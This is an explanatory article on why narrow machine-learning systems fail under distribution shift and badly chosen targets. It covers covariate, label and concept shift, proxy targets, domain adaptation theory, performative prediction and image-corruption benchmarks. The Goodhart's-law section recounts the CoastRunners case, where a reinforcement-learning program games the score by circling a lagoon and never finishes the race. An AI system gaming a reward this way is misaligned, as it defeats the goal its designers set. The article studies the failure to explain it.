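# How narrow AI systems fail when conditions change or the problem is set wrongly

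## What it means for the data to change or the problem to be set wrongly

A narrow AI system is a machine-learning system trained for one task, such as estimating the chance that a hospital patient has sepsis, detecting fraudulent card payments or ranking loan applicants. Some of these systems do well in testing but badly in use, for one of two reasons. The data may have changed since training, so that the patterns the model learned no longer fit new cases. Or the team may have trained the model to predict something other than what its users care about, in which case its predictions can stay accurate for years while the people who rely on them make bad decisions.

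### Training and testing a model

Most narrow systems are built with supervised learning. To predict hospital readmission, for example, a team collects past cases, each with inputs (x), such as age, blood pressure and previous admissions, and a recorded outcome (y), which is whether the patient came back to hospital. A training program starts with a rule that predicts y from x. It measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes, adjusts the rule's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats these two steps many times.

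Low error on the training cases is weak evidence that a model is good, because a flexible enough model can memorise them. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* compares this to a student who memorises the answers to previous years' exam papers and freezes at a new question. So the team sets some cases aside before training, usually at random, and scores the finished model on those. Because these cases had no part in shaping the model, its average error on them is a fair estimate of its error on further cases of the same kind. Careful teams hold back two sets, one for choosing among candidate models and a test set to use once, at the end. The textbook acknowledges that the line between the two blurs in practice, since few teams can get a new test set for every round of experiments. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*,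 calls this splitting of the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

A test score is a sound estimate of how a model will do on future cases if the training, test and future cases all come independently from one distribution, which statisticians call the IID assumption (independent and identically distributed). A random split makes this true of the training and test sets, but not of next year's patients. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give students this claim to consider: if a team trains an X-ray model on data from a few hospitals and splits the data at random, the test score is always a good indicator of how the model will do in those same hospitals. The claim fails when one of the hospitals buys a new scanner, because the old data contain no images from it.

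Corfield, in *Projection and Projectability*, connects this difficulty to the philosophical problem of induction, the question of what justifies extending a pattern from observed cases to other times and places. Hardt reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings of image models carry over well from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. A published test is therefore a safer guide to which of two image models is better than to how often either will be wrong.

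### One risk score, from goal to decision

An imaginary hospital has a few nurses who can phone patients after discharge. It wants them to call the patients whom a call would help most, but no column in its records shows how much a call would help each patient.

The team therefore picks a target, the recorded quantity that the model will learn to predict. Suppose it picks an unplanned return to the same hospital within 30 days, mainly because the records hold this for every past patient. The data then count a patient who goes back to a different hospital, or dies at home, as a good result, and the model puts a patient who would return no matter what a nurse told her at the top of the list. If the hospital has set the problem wrongly, it did so when it chose this target, before anyone trained a model.

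Kellis's *Dataset Shift*, slides for an MIT course on machine learning in healthcare, lists what might differ between a hospital in Boston and one in San Francisco: the imaging machines, the age and health of the patients, the treatments doctors prefer, and environmental and socioeconomic factors. A model trained in one city learns that city's mix. Training data can also be unlike any real clinic from the start. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a start-up its writers once advised, which was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. Telling the two groups apart would have been easy but useless as a test for the disease, because they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet, alcohol consumption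 and much else.

Age in that example is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Shortcuts come from the data, and the model learns them because training rewards the use of anything that predicts the target. In the imaginary hospital, a ward code might predict returns because that ward used to send people home too early. Once the ward changes its policy, a model that relies on the code will make wrong predictions.

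The model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose a threshold above which a nurse calls the patient. The hospital might choose 25% because that gives the nurses about as many patients as they can call. That choice depends on a forecast of how many patients will score above 25%, which becomes outdated if the patients change.

Once the nurses start calling patients, their calls change the data. If the calls work, high-scoring patients stop coming back, the records show them as low-risk, and a model retrained on those records will take them off the list. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a similar effect in lending. A bank notices that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in sneakers default, so it starts lending by footwear. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords and is no more creditworthy than before.

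### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The terminology is inconsistent. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found half a dozen names for the general idea, including "changing environments" and "fracture points", and one paper with two conflicting definitions of covariate shift. They define the general idea as a difference between training and use in the joint distribution P(x, y), which is how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs.

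The joint distribution P(x, y) factors in two ways. It equals P(x) times P(y|x), where P(x) is how often each kind of case occurs and P(y|x) is how likely each outcome is for that kind of case. It also equals P(y) times P(x|y), where P(y) is how common each outcome is and P(x|y) describes what the cases with that outcome look like. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

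Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. The textbook's example is a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The pictures look different, but what counts as a cat is the same. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University define a model's expected error as its error on each sort of case, averaged with P(x) as the weights. Suppose the hospital's model errs on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. With four younger patients to every older one, it errs on 8% overall. If older patients come to make up 60% of admissions, the overall error rate rises to 14%, even though the rate for each age group is unchanged.

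Under label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. An outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with that outcome look the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a team that trains a pneumonia detector in August on X-rays from a year in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. For months the model flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. Pneumonia patients' lungs look the same in winter, but there are far more such patients. Lipton and colleagues reason that the true rate is probably above 5%, because the model was trained on a population where pneumonia was rare and should lean towards "no" in doubtful cases. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists public health measures, demographic change and new clinical practice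 as other causes of label shift.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the relationship between inputs and their labels. For example, the name for the same fizzy drink varies across the United States. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change, so a patient with identical symptoms may get a diagnosis one year and not another. Kellis gives the example of diabetes labels that a program derives from health records, whose meaning may change over time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues regard concept shift as the hardest kind of shift to deal with. It can also be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. If everyone agreed tomorrow to call cats dogs, the pictures would stay the same.

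Label shift and concept shift are easy to confuse because P(y|x) changes under both. Lipton and colleagues point out that during an epidemic, a patient with a cough becomes much more likely to have pneumonia. Under label shift, the new base rate accounts for all of that change, so a team that knows the rate can calculate the correction. After a concept shift, the team needs new cases with new labels.

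Real changes rarely come one at a time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where both parts of the distribution change together, because they considered these rarer and, as of 2012, impossible to solve. Hospitals give reason to doubt that such cases are rarer, since a merger can bring new patients, new machines and new coding rules in the same month.

### Proxies and problem specification

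A proxy is a target that stands in for something people care about but cannot measure directly. Choosing one is part of problem specification, often called "problem formulation", which means choosing the target, population, time span and decision that turn a human goal into a prediction task. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that wants to lend to creditworthy people and predicts the probability of a missed payment instead. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes an employer who wants personable sales staff but cannot say how to measure that quality, and so uses predicted sales figures because they are easy to monitor.

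The people in these cases were not careless. Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team and followed its work, including a project on car loans. They found that the team negotiated the problem throughout, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind. The question guided the search for data, but the available data influenced the question just as much. Since nearly every target is a proxy to some degree, what matters for a given system is how far the proxy differs from the goal, and for whom.

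The standard example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime, which inherits whatever bias the police have in whom they arrest. Testing on held-out data does not reveal this bias, because the test labels come from the same arrest records and the score measures only how well the model predicts those labels. When the training and test data carry the same mistakes, Passi and Barocas write, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes." This kind of systematic error, which often differs between groups, is called label choice bias. It occurred on a large scale in a health algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost instead of need.

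Under distribution shift, the model no longer does its task. Its score falls once the true outcomes come in, and newer data may fix the problem. When the task is specified wrongly, the model does the wrong task well, so no score falls, and more data of the same kind only makes it better at that task.

Both problems can occur together. If a second hospital opens near the imaginary one and takes some of its returning patients, returns to the first hospital drop even though nobody is healthier. A team can retrain the model to predict the new figure perfectly, but the link between the proxy and the goal has changed, and the team can detect this only by measuring the goal.

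### AUROC, calibration and positive predictive value

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures how well the model ranks people and doesn't depend on a threshold. Calibration is how closely predicted values match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. A model can rank patients perfectly and still overstate everyone's risk threefold. Positive predictive value is the share of a model's alerts that are correct, and is usually the figure that people receiving the alerts notice.

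Positive predictive value depends on prevalence, the share of cases that have the outcome. The table shows this for a model with a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80 of every 100 patients who have the outcome) and a specificity of 90% (it leaves 90 of every 100 patients without the outcome unflagged). Only the prevalence changes between rows. The 10% and 0.2% rows use the rates that MIT's lecture notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* suggest for COVID among patients and fraud among card payments.

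| Prevalence | Cases with the outcome, per 10,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 16 | 998 | 1.6% |

A fall in prevalence from 20% to 5% cuts the positive predictive value from 67% to 30%, although the model has not changed. A nurse who used to find two real cases in every three alerts now finds fewer than one, and may reasonably stop trusting the model. The AUROC stays the same because it compares positive cases with negative ones, regardless of how many there are of each. But the model is no longer calibrated, so a patient whose predicted risk of 50% was correct at the old prevalence has a true risk of about 17% at the new one.

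The same arithmetic can be run in reverse to estimate prevalence, and Lipton and colleagues base their method on this. At 20% prevalence this model flags 24% of patients, and at 5% it flags 13.5%. An analyst who sees the share of flagged patients drop to 13.5%, and who knows the sensitivity and specificity from the original test, can calculate that prevalence is now 5% without checking any diagnoses. The calculation assumes label shift, meaning that sick patients look as they did before and so do healthy ones. If the new patients are also milder cases, sensitivity will probably have fallen too, and the estimate will be wrong. Testing the assumption requires confirmed outcomes, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* treats their scarcity after deployment as an open problem.

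### Where the word "brittle" comes from

People often call systems that fail in these ways brittle. A brittle metal breaks with little bending beforehand, while a ductile one deforms first, which gives warning. Software engineers borrowed the word for programs that seem reliable until they receive unusual data, and systems engineers contrast it with graceful degradation, a gradual loss of performance. In the 1980s it became a common criticism of expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules and failed badly just outside the area those rules covered. Writers now apply it to machine learning. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), for example, uses it for narrow systems whose performance drops when inputs depart from the training distribution.

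The metaphor of brittleness fits only some of these failures. Under slow label shift, a risk score's alerts get a little worse each month rather than failing suddenly. A model with the wrong target may keep predicting that target well however conditions change, but its predictions still don't tell people what they wanted to know.

### Kinds of evidence

Studies of these failures mostly trade control against realism. A theorem, such as an error bound for a stated kind of shift, covers every case that meets its assumptions, but someone still has to show that a particular clinic meets them. An experimenter who blurs an image or changes one word in a sentence knows exactly what changed, though users may never encounter that change. Benchmarks built from real differences between hospitals, cameras or years are more realistic, but they make the cause of a drop in performance harder to identify.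 External validation, which tests a finished model on data from a place or period not used to build it, gives a fair estimate of performance in that setting but only weak evidence about the next. Drift monitoring, which checks a deployed model's inputs, outputs or errors over time, can catch slow change, but outcomes arrive late and the model's own use may have altered them.

Most of this work scores models against the recorded target, which can reveal shift but will usually miss a wrong specification. Finding a wrong specification takes an auditor with the model's scores and a second measure of what people wanted, and companies seldom hand over both. Case reports from court files, public inquiries and accident investigations establish that a harm happened and often how, but they give no rate because they leave out systems that worked. Studies of human oversight test whether people with the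 knowledge and authority to check, override, change or withdraw a system notice errors in time. A laboratory volunteer who knows that the researchers are watching may do better or worse than a nurse at the end of a night shift.

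## What theory can and cannot guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average, so statisticians can use it to judge how far to trust a held-out score. With 1,000 test cases, the true error rate is within about 4 percentage points of the measured one, at 95% confidence. The inequality depends on the IID assumption, and *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) starts from the fact that this assumption fails once the data have shifted. Theorists have since worked out which guarantees they can still give, and what extra assumptions each one requires.

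### A bound on error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result. It covers yes-or-no predictions and any model from a chosen class, such as all linear classifiers:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + D + λ

D measures how much the old and new inputs differ. Two models in the class may make different predictions on some share of the old data and on a different share of the new data. D is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair of models. Ben-David and colleagues write D as half of a quantity called the HΔH-divergence. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single model in the class can achieve.

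To prove the bound, let h be the hospital's model and h* the best single model for both datasets. On the new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. The rate at which they disagree on the new data is at most the rate on the old data plus D. On the old data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So the error of h on the new data is at most its error on the old data, plus D, plus λ, the sum of h*'s errors on the two datasets.

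Suppose a model has an error rate of 8% on old patients, D is 10 percentage points and λ is 3 percentage points. The error rate on new patients is then at most 21%, and it may be much lower.

The hospital can estimate the first two terms. The 8% comes from its test set. To estimate D, it labels every old case 0 and every new case 1 and trains a classifier to tell them apart from their inputs, so it doesn't need the new cases' outcomes. If the best classifier in the class does no better than chance, no model in the class can distinguish the two sets of inputs. Finding the best classifier usually takes too much computation, so in practice an analyst uses a good one, which tends to underestimate D. The full theorem also adds a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of cases grows.

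The hospital cannot estimate the third term, λ, without the new patients' outcomes, because λ depends on how well h* does on those patients. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that a team with enough labelled new cases to estimate λ accurately would not need the old model. In their experiment, which classified product reviews as positive or negative, they judged λ to be negligible and left it out. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls λ the "nonestimable term" and reports a similar term in all the bounds of this type.

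### Why nobody can simply assume the last term away

An old model can fail under covariate shift, where the inputs change but each kind of case keeps the same chance of each outcome, even if the new inputs look much like the old ones. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*.

Their counterexample can be restated as an imaginary blood test. The old patients have readings of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and none has the disease. The new patients have readings of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and all have it. Covariate shift holds, because no reading has one outcome in the old data and another in the new. The two sets of readings are also spread almost identically over almost the same range, and finer spacing can make the difference arbitrarily small. Suppose the model predicts disease below a single cut-off. One cut-off is perfect for the old patients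 and another for the new ones, but no cut-off suits both, and any that is perfect for the old patients is wrong about nearly every new one. In the bound, fine spacing makes D tiny and λ close to 1.

No real blood test behaves like this, but the example exposes a real weakness. Patient records with hundreds of fields almost never repeat exactly, so old and new data will seldom contain the same input. Almost any pattern of outcomes is then consistent with covariate shift, so the assumption rules out little on its own. A team that relies on it is also assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes, which is a separate and often more doubtful claim.

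Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that when a learning method has no outcomes from the new setting, covariate shift combined with either similar inputs or a small λ cannot guarantee success. A guarantee requires both similar inputs and a small λ. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. For some problems, however, most of those cases can come from the new setting without outcomes, which often makes them far cheaper to collect.

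### Reweighting old cases

When covariate shift holds and the old data cover the new cases, importance weighting corrects for the shift exactly. Shimodaira set out the method in 2000 in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

The derivation takes one step. A model's error on new data is its error on each kind of case x, averaged with the new frequencies P_new(x). Multiply and divide by the old frequencies:

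Σ P_new(x) · error(x) = Σ P_old(x) · [P_new(x) / P_old(x)] · error(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the old data, with each case weighted by w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x). The step is valid only if error(x) is the same in both settings, which holds under covariate shift.

The hospital model described earlier has a 5% error rate on younger patients and 20% on older ones, and older patients went from 20% to 60% of admissions. Each older patient gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and each younger one a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The table uses 100 test cases from before the shift to compare this model (A) with a second one (B) that has a 10% error rate on both groups.

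| Model | Errors among 80 younger patients | Errors among 20 older patients | Unweighted error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 8% | (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 3) / 100 = 14% |
| B | 8 | 2 | 10% | (8 × 0.5 + 2 × 3) / 100 = 10% |

Model A is better on the old mix of patients, but B is better on the new one, and the hospital can find this out without any new outcomes. It can use the same weights in training, so that an error on an older patient counts six times as much as an error on a younger one. Shimodaira showed that weighting in training helps when the model is too simple to capture the true relationship everywhere. If the model can represent the true relationship, then with enough data unweighted training is better, because the weights only add noise.

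The method fails if the old data contain no examples of a kind of case that appears in the new data. If the hospital had never admitted anyone over 80, calculating the weight for such patients would mean dividing by zero, and reweighting younger patients' records could not show how the model handles them. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes this lack of coverage as typical of many modern problems with large numbers of inputs.

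Rare cases cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a group made up 0.1% of old admissions and makes up 30% of new ones, so each of its members gets a weight of 300. A test set of 10,000 has about ten of them, and each error among those ten raises the estimated error rate by three percentage points. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 10,000 weighted cases hold about as much information as 110 ordinary ones. The estimate is right on average, but it varies so much from one test set to another that it is close to useless for any one hospital.

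In most applications, the weights are also estimates. Reweighting can make a model worse when the old and new inputs do not fully overlap. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues constructed pairs of problems that look identical in the available data. Choosing weights to make the old inputs resemble the new ones greatly improves the model in one problem and makes it far worse in the other. An analyst who has no outcomes from the new conditions cannot tell which problem she has.

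### Changes that leave the inputs alone

Concept shift is the worst case for all these methods. Two hospitals might see the same distribution of symptoms, even though the relation between symptoms and disease has changed at only one of them. Any statistic of the inputs or the model's predictions then has the same distribution at both hospitals, because the model computes its predictions from the inputs. An alarm built on such statistics will go off equally often at both, so it detects the change no more often than it raises a false alarm. Importance weighting doesn't help either, because the input frequencies haven't changed and every weight equals 1.

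In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a repairable and an unrepairable shift. They used a program that sorts requests by what the user wants and answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. They computed a certificate from a sample of labelled requests, which is a statistical guarantee that at least 90% of the program's answers are correct. The guarantee covers only requests from the same distribution as the sample.

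In the first simulation, requests that the program could not handle rose to 30% of traffic, which is a label shift. Under the old threshold, the share of answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the true new proportions raised it to 93.5%, but the program then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, the program answered 68.7% of requests and got 86.7% of those right, which is below the promised level.

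In the second simulation, the researchers kept the requests the same but turned a fraction of the program's confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting could not help because the requests had not changed. When the fraction was 5%, a new certificate based on fresh labels brought the share of correct answers back to 91.3%, but the program then answered only about half of the requests. At 10%, the procedure could certify nothing. A monitor that checked the true answer for 5% of requests was slow, detecting a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

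These simulations used one dataset and a shift the researchers invented, so the percentages are little evidence of how any real service would perform. The number of fresh labels needed does carry over, because it follows from the binomial distribution. Priye and colleagues calculate that to certify 90% accuracy separately for fifty groups, with an 80% chance of success in each, a team needs 450 labelled answers per group if the true error rate is 5%. If the true error rate is 9%, it needs 13,407, so a system is much harder to re-certify once it has drifted close to the 10% error limit.

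Real concept shifts often come with some change in the inputs, which may prompt someone to investigate. That change does not show whether predictions have become worse, or in which direction.

### Disputes over the shift theorems

One complaint is that the bounds are too loose to use. In the review experiment, Ben-David and colleagues trained on reviews of one kind of product and tested on reviews of clothing. With books or DVDs as the old data, the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. They warned that the plotted values are not meant as numerical stand-ins for the true error, but defended the bound because its curve had a similar shape to that of the measured error. When they had a few labelled clothing reviews to mix with the old ones, the mixing proportion that minimised the bound also gave low error in the test. The bound therefore helped them choose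 how to mix the data, but it was no use for predicting how often the result would be wrong.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) argues that λ cannot be computed for most practical model classes, and that it often makes the bound very conservative because it adds up errors from both settings. The paper replaces λ with the distance between the old and new rules that link inputs to outcomes. This distance is easier to interpret, but estimating it still requires outcomes from the new setting.

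The dispute matters because the theory inspired a popular family of methods that transform the inputs until old and new cases look alike, while keeping whatever predicts the outcome in the old data. This drives D towards zero but does not control λ. A transformation could line up the old patients who recovered with the new patients who died, and the two sets of inputs would match perfectly while the model got the new cases backwards. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* therefore requires the labelling rules to be close as well as the inputs.

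Ben-David, Luu and colleagues thought a useful assumption should be one that an expert in the field can judge, that a mathematician can state precisely, and that is strong enough to yield a guarantee. In their view, very few of the assumptions in use met all three requirements. A lung specialist can say whether pneumonia looks the same in January as in August, but nobody has an intuition for whether λ, the lowest combined error that a single classifier can reach on the old and new data, is 3% or 30% for linear classifiers. Under the 2010 theory, a hospital with plenty of labelled cases of its own should train on those alone, however much old data is available.

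### Prediction error and the gap behind it

All of these results take the target as given. They concern how well a model will predict the recorded quantity, and they are silent on whether that quantity was the right one. For that a different piece of arithmetic is more useful. For any one kind of case,

prediction − goal = (prediction − expected target) + (expected target − goal)

A system's error on the goal has two parts, prediction error and the gap between the target it predicts and what people wanted to know. More data, a better algorithm or a longer training run can reduce prediction error but not the gap. Adding input variables can even increase the error on the goal.

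A patient at the imaginary hospital has a 30% chance of falling seriously ill within a month. Because some patients go elsewhere or die at home, her chance of returning to this hospital is 20%. A first model, trained on few cases, predicts 25%, which is 5 points off both her chance of returning and her chance of illness. The hospital then collects ten times as much data, and the new model predicts exactly 20%. Its error in predicting returns is now zero, but its error in measuring illness has doubled to 10 points. The first model's overestimate of returns had partly cancelled the gap between returns and illness. A hospital can't count on errors cancelling this way, but it also can't assume that a model with a better test score measures illness better.

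In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) make the same split in model building. In the measurement step, a team decides how recorded data will represent the thing it cares about. In the prediction step, it trains a model to predict the resulting target. Held-out data can test only the prediction step. Guerdan and colleagues argue that every predictive model includes a measurement step, though often nobody has written it down. They list five published methods for combining human and machine decisions that all assume, in effect, that the target and the goal are the same thing.

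The gap between what a system predicts and what it is meant to achieve can be invisible on average and still affect some groups more than others. Suppose a health programme aims to help the sickest patients and admits those whose predicted annual cost is above $9,000. Group A's care costs $2,000 a year per chronic illness. Group B has worse access to doctors, so its care costs $1,600 per illness. Even with a perfect cost predictor, group A qualifies above 4.5 illnesses (9,000 / 2,000) and group B above about 5.6 (9,000 / 1,600).

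A patient with five illnesses is therefore selected if she belongs to group A, where her care costs $10,000, but not if she belongs to group B, where it costs $8,000. The model predicts both costs correctly, with an AUROC for cost of 1 and perfect calibration in both groups. A cut-off of $7,200 for group B would remove this disparity, but finding that figure requires counting illnesses, which means measuring the goal.

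*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of gap in data from a US health survey of about 18,000 adults. The survey records whether a doctor has ever diagnosed each person with diabetes and includes a blood test for everyone. The researchers trained a model to predict the doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index, race and ethnicity, then compared its risk scores with a better label that combined the diagnosis and the blood test. The scores were too low for every group, and furthest off for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may be less likely to have been diagnosed because they have less access to care. Race and ethnicity were already among the inputs, so the problem was not a missing variable, and the researchers could not have detected it without the blood test.

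### Outcomes that past decisions shaped

The gap in the diabetes data came from poor measurement. Guerdan and colleagues describe four more ways a target can be misleading, all of which arise when someone's decision affects the recorded outcome. Most real uses involve such decisions, since organisations usually buy predictions to act on them.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the classic case of treatment hiding risk. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One method, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The records did show this pattern, because doctors considered asthmatic patients with pneumonia to be in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they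 died less often than other patients. The most accurate model, a neural network, had an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, but it had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers rejected it as too risky and chose logistic regression.

More records, or a test at another hospital with the same practices, would only have confirmed the asthma rule. The records showed who died under the usual care, but the hospitals wanted to know who would die if sent home. To fix this, Caruana and colleagues used a model whose parts doctors can read and edit, so that a doctor could remove the asthma effect. This works for patterns that a doctor recognises as absurd. Any other mistakes of this kind in the unreadable model remained unknown.

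Guerdan and colleagues call this problem intervention effects. A team deciding who gets help, such as a nurse's phone call or a tutor, needs to know each person's risk without the help, while a team deciding who gets an opportunity, such as a loan or release on bail, needs to know the risk if the person gets it. A model trained simply on past outcomes predicts what happened on average, which is neither of these risks. Guerdan and colleagues cite work showing that such a model underestimates the risk of the high-risk people who would respond best to help.

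The records often hold no outcome for some of the people a model will be used to assess, a problem called selective labels. For example, a court can observe whether a defendant commits a new offence on release only if a judge released him. The problem is worse if past judges released some groups less often than others, because the model then has little data on the groups they detained. Guerdan and colleagues call this selection bias, and report that models predicting re-arrest do worse for groups whom courts had historically denied bail.

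Confounding is the hardest of the four to correct. Suppose judges release young defendants only if a relative comes to court to vouch for them, and nobody records whether one came. In the data, young defendants on release rarely reoffend, so a model trained on this data will score all young defendants as low-risk, including those who came alone. An analyst could adjust for the judges' reasons with much the same reweighting as above if they were in the data, but no such adjustment fully works when they are missing.

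### Predictions that change what they predict

A deployed model shapes the outcomes that its owners later use to test and retrain it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of this effect. In its framework, the data distribution depends on which model is in use, so there is no fixed distribution to learn.

Suppose a group of patients has a 30% chance of returning to hospital if no nurse calls. Nurses give more attention to patients with higher predicted risk, which lowers the actual rate to 30% minus half of the prediction. A model that predicts 30% therefore produces an actual rate of 15%. When the hospital retrains it to predict 15%, nurses give these patients less attention and the rate rises to 22.5%. Further retraining gives 18.75%, then about 20.6%, and the figures settle at 20%, where the prediction matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues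 call this a stable point, and they proved that repeated retraining converges to one if the error measure is well behaved and the data do not respond too strongly to the model.

Retraining would never settle if the nurses responded more strongly. If the return rate fell by 1.2 points for every point of predicted risk, a prediction of 30% would cut it to zero. The retrained model would then predict zero, the nurses would stop calling, and the rate would go back to 30%. The theorem requires a limit on the strength of the response, but real hospitals are unlikely to know how strong theirs is.

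A stable model, one whose predictions stay accurate after people act on them, can still do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example about radiotherapy for patients with advanced cancer. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so doctors spare them the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so these patients die even sooner, and the model's predictions still appear accurate.

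In a hypothetical example, 60% of slow-tumour patients and 40% of fast-tumour patients survive six months with radiotherapy, and the two groups are equal in size. A model that ranks patients by tumour type has an AUROC of 0.60. After doctors withdraw treatment from the fast-tumour group, only 20% of that group survives and the AUROC rises to 0.71, so the harm to patients has improved the score. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if such a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has changed no outcomes and was no use for the treatment decision. This result runs against common practice in medicine. It makes stable calibration a poor sign of success for any model meant to change what doctors do, and it complicates drift monitoring.

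### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. The popular version, now known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. One example is the bank in the last chapter that lent to people in Oxford shoes.

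In machine learning, Goodhart's law can apply even when a proxy tracks the goal closely in ordinary cases. Training favors whatever raises the proxy, and the easiest way to raise it may lie in unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. A small average gap between the two in past data does not rule this out.

In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described training a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn reward. The reward was the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the course, not from finishing. Human players who race well also tend to score well, so the score seemed a reasonable proxy for racing well. But the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they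 reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

The program in this game was free to try thousands of strange manoeuvres. A sepsis model that only outputs a number cannot do that, and Goodhart's law affects it mainly through the people around it, who may change what they record once a score depends on those records.

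### How a team can test a target

A held-out score cannot show that a model's target matches the real goal, so Guerdan and colleagues recommend several partial checks. One is to train on one proxy for the goal and test against others. A child welfare agency might train a model to predict whether a family will be referred again, then check whether high scores are also associated with foster placements and hospital stays. Another is to calculate how large the mismatch between target and goal would have to be to change the conclusions. Researchers can also simulate data in which they know the true goal and test whether a method recovers it, although the result depends on whether the simulated mismatch resembles the real one.

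While studying child welfare models, Chouldechova and colleagues devised a thought experiment called the oracle test, which is to assume that a model predicts its target perfectly and consider what could still go wrong. For a hospital, a perfect list of who will return within 30 days would still not show which patients a phone call would help. The test is free and can be done before anyone trains a model, but it reveals only the problems that the people doing it think of. Comparing several proxies can also miss problems, because if a hospital takes them all from its own records, every one will leave out the patients who never come in.

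## Experiments that change the inputs slightly

The error bounds depend on quantities that a team usually cannot measure, so many researchers test models directly. They alter a trained model's inputs, keep the task the same and count the new errors. Most of this work uses photographs, because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. The correct answer does not change, so the experiment is a pure covariate shift.

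These experiments usually start with ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, with 50,000 more for testing. Accuracy here means the share of images for which a model's first guess is right.

### Blur, noise and weather

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs that damage a photograph in 15 ways. Some add the speckle seen in low-light photographs, and others blur the image, cover it with snow, frost or fog, or compress it too much. Each kind of damage comes in five strengths, so the resulting test set, ImageNet-C, has 75 altered versions of each ImageNet test image. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions.

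Fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error on the same corruption, then averaged the 15 ratios. AlexNet, a 2012 network, scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a stronger network from a few years later, scored 76.7%.

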